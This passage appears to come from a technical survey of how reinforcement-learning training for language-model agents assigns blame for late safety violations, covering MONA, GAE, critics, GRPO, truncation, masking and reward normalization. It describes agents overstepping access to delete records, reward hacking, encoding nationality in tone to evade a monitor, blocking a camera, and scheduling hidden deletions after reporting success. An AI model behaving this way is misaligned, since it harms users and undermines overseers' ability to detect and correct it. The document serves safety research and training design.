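Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make a different argument for a short horizon. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In multi-step reward hacking, an early action sets up a later one, and neither would earn the reward alone. An agent can learn such a plan only if training credits the early action with the later reward. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", prevents this by updating each action only on its own immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. To keep the agent useful over many steps, an overseer adds a reward for actions that look likely to help later, judging them without seeing their results.

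Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Unlike the studies above, they measured the unwanted behavior directly.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on good held-out tests.

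In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide on the loan. Nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in the data, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The ordinarily trained agent encoded nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more harshly for some applicants, and almost never triggered the monitor. The MONA agent's decisions were about as accurate as they could be without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect them.

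The first two tasks have only two steps each. The third is a small grid world with longer episodes, in which the agent should push one box into a hole but can earn double by blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes. Farquhar and colleagues varied the agent's horizon. The fully myopic agent did not block the camera, and blocking became more likely as the horizon grew. The approval signal came from a policy that already behaved well. When they added noise to the signal, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

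In the running example, setting γ = 0 means that neither the deletion penalty nor any later gain from the access affects what the agent learns to do at turn 20. Whether it takes the access then depends on whether the overseer recognizes at that turn that the access is excessive. Intermediate values of γ can be worse than either extreme. In the earlier variant, where broad access brings a quick gain of 0.6, the access is worth 0.6γ − γ⁷⁰. This is negative at γ = 1 and zero at γ = 0, but it peaks at +0.55 when γ is about 0.93, close to GiGPO's default.

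MONA's dependence on the overseer's judgment is a major drawback. The agent learns only long plans whose steps look good to the overseer, so it misses good strategies that nobody would have predicted. The overseer's approval also must not depend on real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, the agent learned to influence the copy, and the hidden use of nationality returned. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks or stop a model from pursuing long plans it learned outside this training. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems because they think better monitoring is enough. They present it as preparation for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

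They also describe a compromise in which each action counts only the rewards of the next M steps, and the overseer's approval replaces the later rewards. Under a discount, the weight on later rewards shrinks gradually and never reaches zero. In the variant with the early gain, any M from 1 to 69 would count the 0.6 and leave out the deletion, so the overseer's approval would have to outweigh a reward the agent had already collected.

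## How advantage estimation passes blame back to earlier decisions

Setting γ to 1 stops the discount from weakening a late penalty, but PPO's advantage estimator, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), can still weaken it. GAE has a parameter λ between 0 and 1 that controls how much later events count toward an earlier action. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) describes λ = 0.95 as the usual default for language models.

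GAE first computes an error for each step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This takes the reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state and subtracts its estimate for the current one. The error is negative when a step turns out worse than the critic predicted. The advantage is a weighted sum of the errors from step t onward:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, only the first error counts, so the advantage depends on the next reward and the critic's estimate for the next state. With λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave Gₜ − V(sₜ), the actual return minus the critic's estimate at step t. A low λ reduces noise but makes the advantage more sensitive to the critic's mistakes, and a high λ does the opposite.

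In the running example with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, if each step is a turn, the penalty at turn 90 has a weight of 0.95⁷⁰, or about 0.028, in the advantage at turn 20. If each step is a token, the two turns are 14,000 steps apart and the weight is about 10⁻³¹². Per-token decay matters even within a turn. If the agent decides on the deletion in the first of its 200 tokens at turn 90 and the penalty comes after the last, the penalty's direct weight in the first token's advantage is only about 0.00004.

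### Blame through the critic

These weights apply only to the penalty itself. Blame can also reach the enabling decision through the critic, before any penalty arrives. With the first section's invented probabilities, the agent always completes the task, takes the broad access in 40% of episodes, and deletes the records in half of those. An accurate critic's estimate is 0.8 before turn 20 and falls to 0.5 as soon as the agent takes the broad access. The error at turn 20 is −0.3, and it counts in full toward that turn's advantage, even in episodes where the agent never deletes anything.

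At turn 90 the estimate is still 0.5. The error is −0.5 if the agent deletes the records and +0.5 if it doesn't, and these average to zero. With an accurate critic, λ therefore changes how much the advantage at turn 20 varies between episodes but not its average, which is −0.3. At λ = 1, the advantage is −0.8 in episodes with a deletion and +0.2 in those without. At λ = 0.95, the values are −0.314 and −0.286.

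Now suppose that the critic's estimate doesn't respond to the access and stays at 0.8 until turn 90. The error at turn 20 is then zero, and only the direct effect of what happens at turn 90 remains. The average advantage of taking the broad access, with one step per turn, is:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate critic | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Critic that doesn't respond to the access | 0 | −0.008 | −0.3 |

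If the critic's estimate captures a fraction f of the true change in value at turn 20, the average advantage is −0.3 × [f + (1 − f)λ⁷⁰]. At λ = 0.95 this is close to −0.3f, so the blame on the enabling decision is roughly proportional to f.

The estimate may also fall some time after the decision. The weight from λ then depends on the number of turns between the decision and that fall, not the number between the decision and the penalty. If the estimate falls at turn 25, perhaps because the environment's reply lists what the credential can do, the change reaches the decision at turn 20 with a weight of 0.77. If the estimate falls at turn 80, the weight is 0.05.

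### Why rare, late harms are hard for a critic

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *TPPO* that a critic trained on squared error learns the average return from each state. The rarer a harm is, the less it changes that average, and the less predicting it reduces the critic's error.

If half the agents with broad access delete the records, a critic that gives both access choices the same value adds 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.06 to its average squared error. If only one in a hundred does, the same mistake adds 0.000024, or 1/2,500 as much, so correcting it reduces the critic's training loss very little.

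The critic also has few examples to learn from. At that lower rate, a batch of 256 episodes would include about 102 with broad access and, on average, one deletion. More than a third of batches would contain no deletion at all. Variation in the task reward makes the effect harder still to find. If the agent completed the task 70% of the time with either kind of access, it would take about 35,000 episodes for the difference of 0.01 in average return to reach two standard errors. Meanwhile the policy keeps changing, and the correct values change with it. (A separate critic for cost would at least remove the noise from the task reward.)

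The delay adds another problem if the critic itself is trained with λ below 1. Its target for an early state then depends mostly on its existing estimates for nearby states, so a late penalty takes many updates to affect the early state's estimate.

### Removing decay from the critic's targets

Yuan and colleagues encountered this decay when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The model received a reward at the end of each response, 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under ordinary PPO with λ = 0.95 per token, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

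They blame two problems with the critic. They had initialized it from a reward model, which tends to give unfinished responses low scores, and this made early tokens look better than they were. GAE also multiplied the final reward by λ once for each token between the state being valued and the end of the response. With λ = 0.95, less than 1% of the reward remains after 90 tokens, less than half a turn in the running example.

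VC-PPO first trains the critic on responses from a fixed policy. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic, so the critic's target is the full return, and a lower λ for the policy to limit noise. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, VC-PPO reached 41.9% accuracy with a context of about 8,000 tokens, compared with 5.6% for ordinary PPO. With about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. VC-PPO and GRPO scored nearly the same on science questions and programming problems.

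It is unclear how much of the gain comes from removing the critic's decay. VC-PPO scored much lower, at 29.4%, without separate values of λ for the two networks. But that version probably used λ = 1 for both, because a run with that setting also scored 29.4% and had identical results on two of the other three measures. If so, the comparison shows that the policy benefits from a lower λ, and it doesn't test decay in the critic.

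Yuan and colleagues also argue that using a critic trained with a different λ adds no bias to the policy update. This is true of the estimate V(sₜ) that GAE subtracts as a baseline. But when λ is below 1, GAE also uses the critic's estimates for later states, and errors in those bias the update. In the table above, such an error shrinks the average advantage from −0.3 to −0.008.

With VC-PPO's settings, the critic's target would include the whole penalty, however late it came. But at λ = 0.95 per token, almost none of the penalty would reach the decision at turn 20 directly, so the blame that decision received would depend almost entirely on the critic.

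### How well critics follow changes in value

Training a critic on full returns doesn't guarantee that its estimates will drop at the right moment. Wang and colleagues tested this for PPO with γ = λ = 1, so later rewards counted in full at earlier steps. They stopped an 8-billion-parameter model's solutions to mathematics problems at nine points and had the model continue from each point 128 times. They then compared the critic's estimate at each point with a reference value, the share of continuations that succeeded.

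Between neighboring points, PPO's critic got the direction of change right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, no better than chance. In one solution, a false claim lowered the probability of success by 0.992, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. The experiment used mathematics problems, on which success and failure were both common. A rare harm would probably be harder to track, though the experiment didn't test that.

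TPPO, their alternative, changes how the critic forms its estimates. An ordinary critic predicts the value of each state separately. TPPO's critic outputs an increment at each token, adds up the increments so far, and converts the total from log-odds into a probability. The idea comes from Bayes' rule. If V is the probability of success and logit V is log[V/(1 − V)], then

logit V(sₜ₊₁) − logit V(sₜ) = log [P(aₜ | sₜ, success) / P(aₜ | sₜ, failure)]

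An action lowers the log-odds of success if it is more common in failures than in successes.

Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% with TPPO for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The critic improved much less. When Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of critic on the same fixed policy with the same loss, TPPO's critic identified the direction of changes correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the ordinary critic. For changes more clearly distinguishable from sampling noise, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%.

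Log-odds may help a critic learn about rare harms. Suppose "success" means an episode without a deletion. Taking the broad access lowers the log-odds of success by 1.39 when half of the agents with access delete the records, and still by 0.92 when only one in a hundred does. The probability of success falls by 0.3 in the first case and 0.006 in the second. A critic that works in log-odds therefore has a sizable change to learn in both cases. When deletions are rare, however, it would still have few examples to learn from, and the advantage would remain small because GAE uses the probability rather than the log-odds. TPPO also assumes a single success-or-failure reward at the end, so it would need changes to handle a reward that combines task completion with a penalty.

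### The same blame for every turn

GRPO gives every turn in an episode the same advantage. This avoids both the decay and the critic's errors, but the harmless turns get as much blame as the deletion.

With a large group and no division by the standard deviation, GRPO is equivalent to GAE with λ = 1 and a critic that always predicts the group average. The advantage of taking the broad access therefore averages to the correct value of −0.3, but it is −0.8 or +0.2 in individual episodes.

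GRPO's main weakness for safety appears when violations become rare. If one in a hundred agents with access deletes the records, about 97% of groups of eight contain no deletion. When every episode in such a group completes the task, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal about the access. An accurate critic would still give the access a small negative advantage in those episodes, because it was trained on deletions in earlier batches. GRPO doesn't carry value estimates over from earlier batches, but this also means that a bad value estimate can't suppress the signal from a deletion.

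Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, compared GRPO with PPO on WebShop, a simulated online store, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. GRPO training collapsed in three of the five combinations of task and model, while PPO completed all five. In one of those three, they tried removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty, and using more varied tasks in each batch, but none prevented the collapse. They attribute the collapse to uniform credit and noisy advantages but didn't isolate either cause. The study measured only task reward.

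### Credit for individual turns

Several methods try to give each turn its own credit without the severe decay of token-level GAE. Their tests measured task performance, not safety violations. Whether these methods would help with a late penalty depends mainly on the signal each one needs.

Turn-PPO treats each complete response as one step, both in GAE and in training the critic. It scored higher than token-level PPO in all five combinations tested. The gains were 0.01 to 0.03 on WebShop and larger on Sokoban, where the 7-billion-parameter model's reward rose from 2.90 to 3.74. Li and colleagues say token-level PPO needs γ = λ = 1 because even slightly lower values make early tokens "effectively invisible" over thousands of steps. With turns as steps, they got the best results at γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9.

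Those values would not work well in the running example. Together they multiply the penalty by 0.891 per turn, leaving 0.03% of it after 70 turns. The paper's WebShop prompt allows only ten actions, so even the first action receives about 35% of a reward given after the last.

*CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from TPPO's, also computes one advantage per action, using the critic's estimate just before the action begins. It also adjusts PPO's probability ratio so that long and short actions are clipped similarly. To compare the two kinds of step, the team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on WebShop with λ = 1 and three values of γ. The table shows the task scores.

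| One step is | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a token | 73.74 | 71.86 | 63.02 |
| an action | 74.83 | 78.12 | 73.46 |

Without decay, the choice of step made little difference. At γ = 0.95, the action-level version scored more than ten points higher. Episodes averaged fewer than five actions, so the experiment provides little evidence about delays of 70 turns.

Turn-PPO and CAPO need a reward or penalty attached to a particular turn, and a critic that can predict it. A safety violation would provide that penalty whenever a monitor can detect it. The critic would still have to learn from rare examples, since larger steps don't make violations more common.

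*TRACE* replaces the critic with a frozen copy of the starting model and credits each tool call for progress toward a known correct answer. After each call, it measures the probability this frozen model assigns to the correct answer, given the episode so far. If dₖ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after k calls, plus a small constant, the credit for the next call is log(dₖ/dₖ₊₁). A call that halves d gets log 2, and one that leaves d unchanged gets zero. The method spreads this credit over a short window of turns and adds it to GRPO's usual advantage.

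On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research over a fixed set of documents, TRACE reached 35.6% accuracy with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 30.0% for GRPO. With a 30-billion-parameter model, TRACE reached 42.6% and GRPO 36.4%. Episodes had up to 60 tool turns, but TRACE's main setting uses a window of only three turns ahead. The longest window tested did worse than GRPO, at 28.9%.

A deletion has no correct answer against which to measure progress. TRACE could even reward the decision that enabled the deletion, because an administrator's credential might give the agent information that makes the task's answer easier to predict. A developer could try measuring the probability the frozen model assigns to a short statement that an unauthorized deletion will occur. TRACE doesn't test anything like this and, in discussing its limitations, questions whether the method works without a short,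 known answer.

*GraphHCA* (2026) describes two methods that compare parts of different episodes. GiGPO compares turns taken from the same state. It could use a safety penalty as readily as a task reward, but several episodes would have to reach the same state at turn 20, and at least one of them would have to end in a deletion. GraphGPO combines the episodes into a graph and rewards steps that shorten the path to the goal, so it would give no credit or blame for a violation that leaves that path unchanged.

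**Hindsight credit** measures how much more likely an action was, given the eventual outcome. It uses the ratio h/π, where π is the action's ordinary probability and h is its probability given that outcome.

The ratio works well for the running example, at least in theory. All agents that delete the records have taken the broad access, compared with 40% of agents overall, so the ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5. Multiplying this by the average penalty across all episodes, 0.2, gives an expected penalty of 0.5 after taking the access. That is 0.3 more than average, which matches the advantage of −0.3. A harmless action that is equally common in episodes with and without a deletion has a ratio of 1 and receives no blame. The ratio for the access stays at 2.5 even when only one in a hundred agents with access deletes anything.

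Estimating h is the hard part. According to *GraphHCA*, the original method trained an extra model to do this. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead use the agent's own language model in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They add the successful outcome to the model's prompt, measure the probability it then assigns to each action it took, and divide by the average for the episode. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop it was 73.8%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO. GiGPO did almost as well on both, at 90.8% and 72.8%.

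The method is currently designed to credit success and can't single out the cause of a failure. The ratio multiplies the final reward, so it has no effect when failure scores zero, and Tan and colleagues also remove negative hindsight credit from successful episodes. If an agent deletes records but still counts as successful, the method could give extra credit for the broad access, because that access looks useful for completing the task.

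A version for safety would put the deletion in the prompt and measure how probable each earlier action becomes. The signal would be available after any violation a monitor identified, and a single example might be enough to point to turn 20. However, the result would depend on the model's estimate of what led to the deletion, which could be wrong, and Tan and colleagues didn't test whether the method can assign blame.

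## Time limits, discarded episodes and early termination

Critics, group comparisons and hindsight credit can only use violations that appear in the training data. Training code often stops an episode before the agent has finished and sometimes discards the episode. Either can remove a late penalty, whatever the values of γ and λ.

### Termination and truncation

Termination ends an episode because of the state it has reached, for instance when the agent submits its work. Truncation ends an episode because it has reached a limit on turns, tokens or time, although the agent could have continued. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning environments that reports the two separately. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly distinguish them.

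The distinction matters for the critic's training target. With a one-step target, where r is the reward and s′ the next state:

- after a termination, the target is r, because no further rewards can follow;
- at every other step, including a truncation, the target is r + γV(s′), because the critic's estimate stands in for the rewards that the agent would have gone on to collect.

Using the critic's own estimate in this way is called bootstrapping. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) formalized this treatment of time limits in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* and called it partial-episode bootstrapping. In PPO, it only requires keeping the critic's estimate for the last state in the GAE calculation when a time limit ends the episode.

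They tested bootstrapping at the time limit on tasks where the limit existed only to make training convenient. Two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker, trained in episodes of 300 steps and then had to keep moving for up to a million. PPO with bootstrapping did significantly better than standard PPO, which treated each time limit as a termination. One Hopper agent trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. In another task, the agent pushed a cube to a series of targets, with 50 steps per episode in training and 1,000 in testing, and bootstrapping again gave much better results. These experiments measured task performance.

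### The running example with a cut at turn 80

Suppose a limit stops the agent just before turn 80. The record includes the enabling decision at turn 20 but neither the deletion at turn 90 nor the completion at turn 99, so every recorded reward is 0. With γ = 1 and the first section's invented probabilities, the expected returns from turn 20 are:

| | Broad access | Narrow access | Advantage of broad access |
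|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 0.5 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Cut treated as a termination | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut with an accurate estimate at turn 80 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.3 |

Bootstrapping restores the full blame, even though the episode contains no deletion. Without bootstrapping, cutting the episode short can also reverse which choice is preferred. In the earlier variant with a quick gain of 0.6, broad access is worth −0.4 over the whole episode but +0.6 if the record stops at turn 80.

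However, the critic cannot learn this estimate if every episode stops at turn 80, because the data would contain no deletions or completions to show that broad access lowers the value. Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping depends on reliable predictions, and they recommend varying the starting states. For a language-model agent, developers could start some episodes from saved states late in the task, or let some run to the end. Full-length episodes would not be enough without bootstrapping. If one episode in five ran to the end and the rest counted as terminated at turn 80, the average advantage of broad access would be only −0.06.

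GRPO has no such estimate to add, so a group whose episodes all stop before turn 80 provides no signal.

### Harm after the recorded episode

Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, because the deployed agent will stop at the same point. In that case, Pardo and colleagues recommend setting the value after the limit to zero and suggest telling the agent how much time remains. This is correct for the stated task, but it can make harm near the end worthwhile for the agent, because consequences after the limit don't affect its return.

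Their simplest example has two states. The agent can stay in the first for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1, but the second is a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. An agent that observes the time waits until the last step and then jumps, so the episode ends before it receives any penalty. A Hopper agent that observed the time in 300-step episodes learned something similar. It threw itself forward just before the limit to gain distance, and would have fallen if the episode had continued. If the time limit in the two-state example were treated as truncation instead of termination, an accurate critic with γ = 0.99 would value the trap at −100, and jumping would be worth 1 − 99 = −98.

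Bootstrapping does not help when the agent ends the episode itself. Suppose it schedules a clean-up job that will delete records overnight, then reports at turn 99 that the task is complete. The code records a termination and sets the remaining value to zero. No critic can learn about the deletion, because no episode contains it. The developers would have to keep the environment running after the agent stops and penalize the episode for any later harm, or inspect the final state for scheduled jobs and leftover access.

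### Masking truncated responses

Developers using GRPO commonly either score a truncated response as a failure or mask it, which means leaving its tokens out of the loss. *DAPO* (2025), a training method for mathematical reasoning, popularized masking under the name "overlong filtering". Masking is meant to avoid penalizing a sound argument just because it ran out of space. Adding it to GRPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%.

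*DAPO* also introduced a gradual length penalty. It is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then falls linearly to −1 at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. Adding it raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. *DAPO* tested its techniques by adding them one after another, so neither gain measures a technique's effect on its own.

Later studies found that the benefit of masking depends on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with a negative reward at four limits for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of common training techniques, tested masking on 8-billion-parameter models.

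| Length limit (tokens) | Effect of masking on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | Clear benefit in both studies |
| 16,000 | Clear benefit (Liu, Yang and colleagues) |
| 20,000 | Small benefit (Liu, Liu and colleagues) |
| 24,000 | Benefit fades (Liu, Yang and colleagues) |
| 32,000 | Slight loss (Liu, Yang and colleagues) |

At the longest limit, the model scored 70.2% on AIME 2024 with masking and 71.4% without, a gap not much larger than the noise, but masking also lowered the scores on the other three benchmarks. Liu, Liu and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Under a short limit, many truncated responses are reasonable but long, whereas at 20,000 tokens most are repetitive or would never end, so they usually deserve a low score.

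He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, were less impressed by masking even at 8,000 tokens, where the limit initially truncated about 40% of responses. They point out that if a truncated response scores 0, expected accuracy on a problem is a product:

probability of finishing × accuracy when finished

Masking truncated responses and leaving them out of the group average means that training optimizes only the second factor, accuracy on finished responses. That accuracy rose, but more and more responses ran over the limit and overall training accuracy fell, which He and colleagues say appears to be a form of reward hacking. When they tested the models with 32,000 tokens, masking brought no gain. Training without a mask preserved accuracy at that length and cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. They left masking out of their final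 method.

All four studies measured accuracy on mathematics or programming problems, where the model gives a single response and has no later steps in which to act unsafely. When an agent's episode is cut off, masking it also removes any violation that happened before the cut.

### What a mask does to a violation

Consider again the group of eight episodes in which four agents take broad access and one of those deletes the records. This time the deleting agent runs out of turns before it completes the task, so it scores −1 while the other seven score 1. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

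| Treatment of the truncated episode | Deleting episode | Each other episode | Sum for broad access | Sum for narrow access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | −1.75 | +0.25 | −1 | +1 |
| Masked, but kept in the group average | 0 | +0.25 | +0.75 | +1 |
| Masked and left out of the average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving the episode out of the average removes the violation entirely. Keeping it in preserves a little of the signal, because the update favors the agents that had access and did not delete, which indirectly makes deletion less likely. But the gap between narrow and broad access shrinks from 2 to 0.25.

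Masking could also teach an agent to keep going after a violation. If the agent deletes the records and then finishes, GRPO discourages every turn of the episode, including the one that ended it, but if the agent runs over the limit after the deletion, GRPO discourages none of them. Over time this could make overrunning more likely, much as the truncation rate rose in He and colleagues' experiment. None of these studies tested whether it does.

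A filter on task success can also discard violations. *DAPO* discards any group in which every response is correct or every response is wrong, since such groups normally give no signal. If all eight agents in a group complete the task but one also deletes records, a filter that checks only completion would discard the group. He and colleagues instead discard groups whose advantages are all zero, which would keep this group as long as the penalty is part of the reward.

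### Truncated episodes in agent training

In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 10% to 15% of their web research agents' episodes hit a token or turn limit without a valid answer. They mask these "void" episodes but keep them in the group average with a reward of −0.2. Under this rule, a void episode with a violation would receive the same reward as one without.

Masking worked badly in *SWE-Master*, where Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter agent to fix software bugs. Early in training, limits truncated about 20% of episodes. Many of these agents were stuck in cycles of writing and rerunning tests, and 24.3% of them had already fixed the bug but not submitted the fix. The developers of DeepSWE, an earlier agent, had reported that masking such episodes made training more stable. When Song and colleagues tried it, the reward declined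 steadily and training collapsed.

Their solution is to submit whatever the agent has produced when the limit arrives, run the tests, and give half the usual reward if the tests pass. With this change, the reward rose steadily and episodes grew longer. Song and colleagues attribute the difference from DeepSWE to their agent's extensive earlier training on example episodes and to their harder, more varied tasks, but they tested neither explanation. Their comparison changes both the mask and the forced submission, so it does not isolate the effect of masking. Both this study and the one by Zeng and colleagues measured task performance, not safety.

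Forced submission may offer a way to handle late harm without a critic. At the time limit, a checker could inspect the environment for unauthorized changes and for access the agent should not have. In the example where the episode is cut at turn 80, the checker could penalize the agent for holding an administrator's credential it has not used, before it deletes anything. The factor of one half should not apply to this penalty, or running out of time would halve it.

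Song and colleagues also mask episodes that fail because of infrastructure errors, such as a container that does not start. This makes sense when the agent did not cause the error. But an agent that deletes the wrong files might crash its own environment, and the mask would then hide the violation that caused the crash.

### Ending the episode at a violation

Developers can also end an episode as soon as the agent does something unsafe. Let c be the penalty and F the expected return from the next turn onward if the episode continued. The return from the violating turn is −c + γF if the episode continues and −c if it ends. Ending the episode therefore changes the return by −γF, which is an extra penalty when F is positive and a reward when F is negative.

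In the running example with γ = 1, an agent that deletes the records still earns 1 for completing the task if the episode continues. Ending the episode removes that reward and lowers the return from 0 to −1. The advantage of deleting doubles from −0.5 to −1, and that of taking broad access doubles from −0.3 to −0.6. Deletion also becomes worse than harmless failure, instead of equal to it.

The code must record this ending as a termination. If it records a truncation, an accurate critic adds back the lost completion reward, which cancels the extra penalty.

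The size of that penalty depends on how much reward the agent can still expect to earn. In a driving task built by Pardo and colleagues, a car waits in a queue and earns 1 for reaching an exit before time runs out. Staying in the queue advances it with probability 0.5. Overtaking advances it with probability 0.8 but carries a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode without a further penalty. When the car is one slot from the exit with two steps left, waiting first gives a 90% chance of success and overtaking first gives 88%. With one step left, the chances are 50% and 80%, so the best policy is to overtake. Their PPO agent learned to adapt its risk-taking to the remaining time. A separate penalty for collisions would still give the agent some reason to avoid them at the last step.

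Future return can be negative when each turn carries a penalty, which developers may add to encourage speed. KL penalties in the reward can have the same effect. Suppose the turn penalty is 0.02 and it is clear at turn 20 that the agent cannot complete the task. The remaining 79 turns would add penalties of 1.58. A violation that ends the episode and is penalized by 1 would increase the return by 0.58, so training would encourage it. With these numbers, the same is true whenever an agent that cannot complete the task has more than 50 turns left. Letting the agent give up without a penalty removes this incentive, as does making the violation penalty larger than all the turn penalties a violation could avoid.

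### Training on early-terminated problems

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) uses early termination as a general method for constrained problems. It replaces the constrained problem with one whose episodes can end early, and reports that both problems have the same optimal policy and value. A reinforcement learning algorithm with no mechanism for handling constraints can then solve the new problem.

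When the budget in the running example allows no violations, a policy that never violates the constraint earns the same return in both problems. The equivalence requires every violating policy to earn less than that once its episodes end early. Losing the completion reward of 1 is enough to deter broad access that brings an extra 0.6, but not access that brings an extra 1.5. The second case also needs a termination penalty of more than 0.5.

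Early termination also limits what the agent sees. If an untrained agent had a 2% chance of a violation at each turn, only about 14% of episodes would reach turn 99, so the agent would rarely receive the completion reward. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* calls this the limited state visitation problem and adds context models to reduce it. On several simulated safety benchmarks, the method achieved higher final returns with fewer safety violations. The language-model studies above did not measure both safety violations and task performance, as this work did.

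Zeng and colleagues use early termination for a different kind of violation, malformed tool calls. They first returned an error message and let the agent continue. This worked reasonably well for an 8-billion-parameter model, but a 4-billion-parameter model often collapsed after about 40 training steps and produced large numbers of invalid calls. They now end the episode at the first invalid call and give a reward of −0.2, which is below the 0 given for a wrong answer in the correct format.

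Ending the episode also keeps the agent from practicing how to deal with the consequences, such as by restoring the records from a backup or telling the user what happened. Developers could instead let the episode continue but withhold the completion reward after a deletion. In the running example, this gives the same return of −1 and lets developers reward the agent for reporting or repairing the damage.

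## Normalizing rewards and averaging over length

A penalty of 1 has no fixed weight in the update, even when a monitor has penalized the right turn. Training code usually normalizes rewards or advantages, rescaling them to a standard size so that updates stay comparable across tasks, and then averages the loss over tokens. Both steps can make the weight of one agent's penalty depend on what the other agents did and how much they wrote.

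### Running reward scaling in PPO

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) describes several steps that the standard PPO code adds to the basic algorithm. In one of them, the code keeps a running discounted sum of rewards and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of that sum, without subtracting the mean. Because this divides all rewards by the same number, a penalty of 1 still offsets a completion reward of 1.

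The code also clips rewards to a preset range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10, which can weaken a penalty. In the running example, suppose the sum restarts with every episode and nearly all agents complete the task without deleting anything. The sum is then 0 on 99 turns and 1 on the last, so its standard deviation is about 0.1 and scaling turns the completion reward into about 10. A penalty of 1 becomes about −10 and a penalty of 5 becomes about −50. If the code clips at 10 after scaling, both count as about −10, so raising the penalty from 1 to 5 to outweigh the task reward has no effect.

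A constant scale would at least let developers calculate where clipping begins. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that dividing rewards by a constant worked as well as dividing by a running scale on simulated robot tasks. On three of the robots, scaling rewards more than doubled the average reward.

### Normalizing across a batch of turns

Return batch normalization, the method that Liu and colleagues used in GEM, rescales returns instead of rewards. It takes the return Gₜ from every turn of every episode in the batch and computes

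Aₜ = (Gₜ − mean(G)) / std(G)

Suppose eight agents in the running example all complete the task and one of them also deletes the records. With γ = 1, the return is 0 on the deleting agent's turns 0 to 90 and 1 on the other 709 turns in the batch. Normalization turns these values into −2.79 and +0.36. The deleting agent's last nine turns also get +0.36, because the return from turn 91 onward no longer includes the penalty.

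The normalized penalty for a deletion is larger when deletions are rarer. With one deletion in a batch of 256 such episodes, the turns up to the deletion get −16.7. If all eight agents in a batch delete the records, the turns up to the deletion get only −0.31, and the turns after it get +3.18.

In GEM, this method consistently improved on the plain policy gradient and matched or outperformed PPO and GRPO on task return in all eight environments.

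### Normalizing across a group

To see what GRPO's comparison of whole episodes does to a safety signal, consider a cost of 1 for each violating episode and 0 for the rest. If k of N episodes violate, the standardized cost is √((N − k)/k) for a violating episode and −√(k/(N − k)) for a clean one. In a group of eight, this gives:

| Violating episodes | Standardized cost if violating | Standardized cost if clean |
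|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none are clean |

(Some code divides by N − 1 when it computes the standard deviation, which gives 2.47 for a single violation.)

A violation by a single agent therefore counts for much more than its nominal penalty, while a violation by all eight has no effect on the advantages. The size of the penalty may not matter. If all eight agents complete the task and one deletes the records, that agent's episode gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.01 or 100.

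Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, observed the zero signal in training. On problems their model could not solve, GRPO's policy loss stayed at zero, and on easy problems it fell to zero once accuracy reached 100%. A harmful habit that every agent shares would also go uncorrected. Some of the signal remains when most agents share the habit. If 90% of episodes contain a violation, about 43% of groups of eight have no clean episode. In a group with exactly one clean episode, that episode gets an advantage of +2.65.

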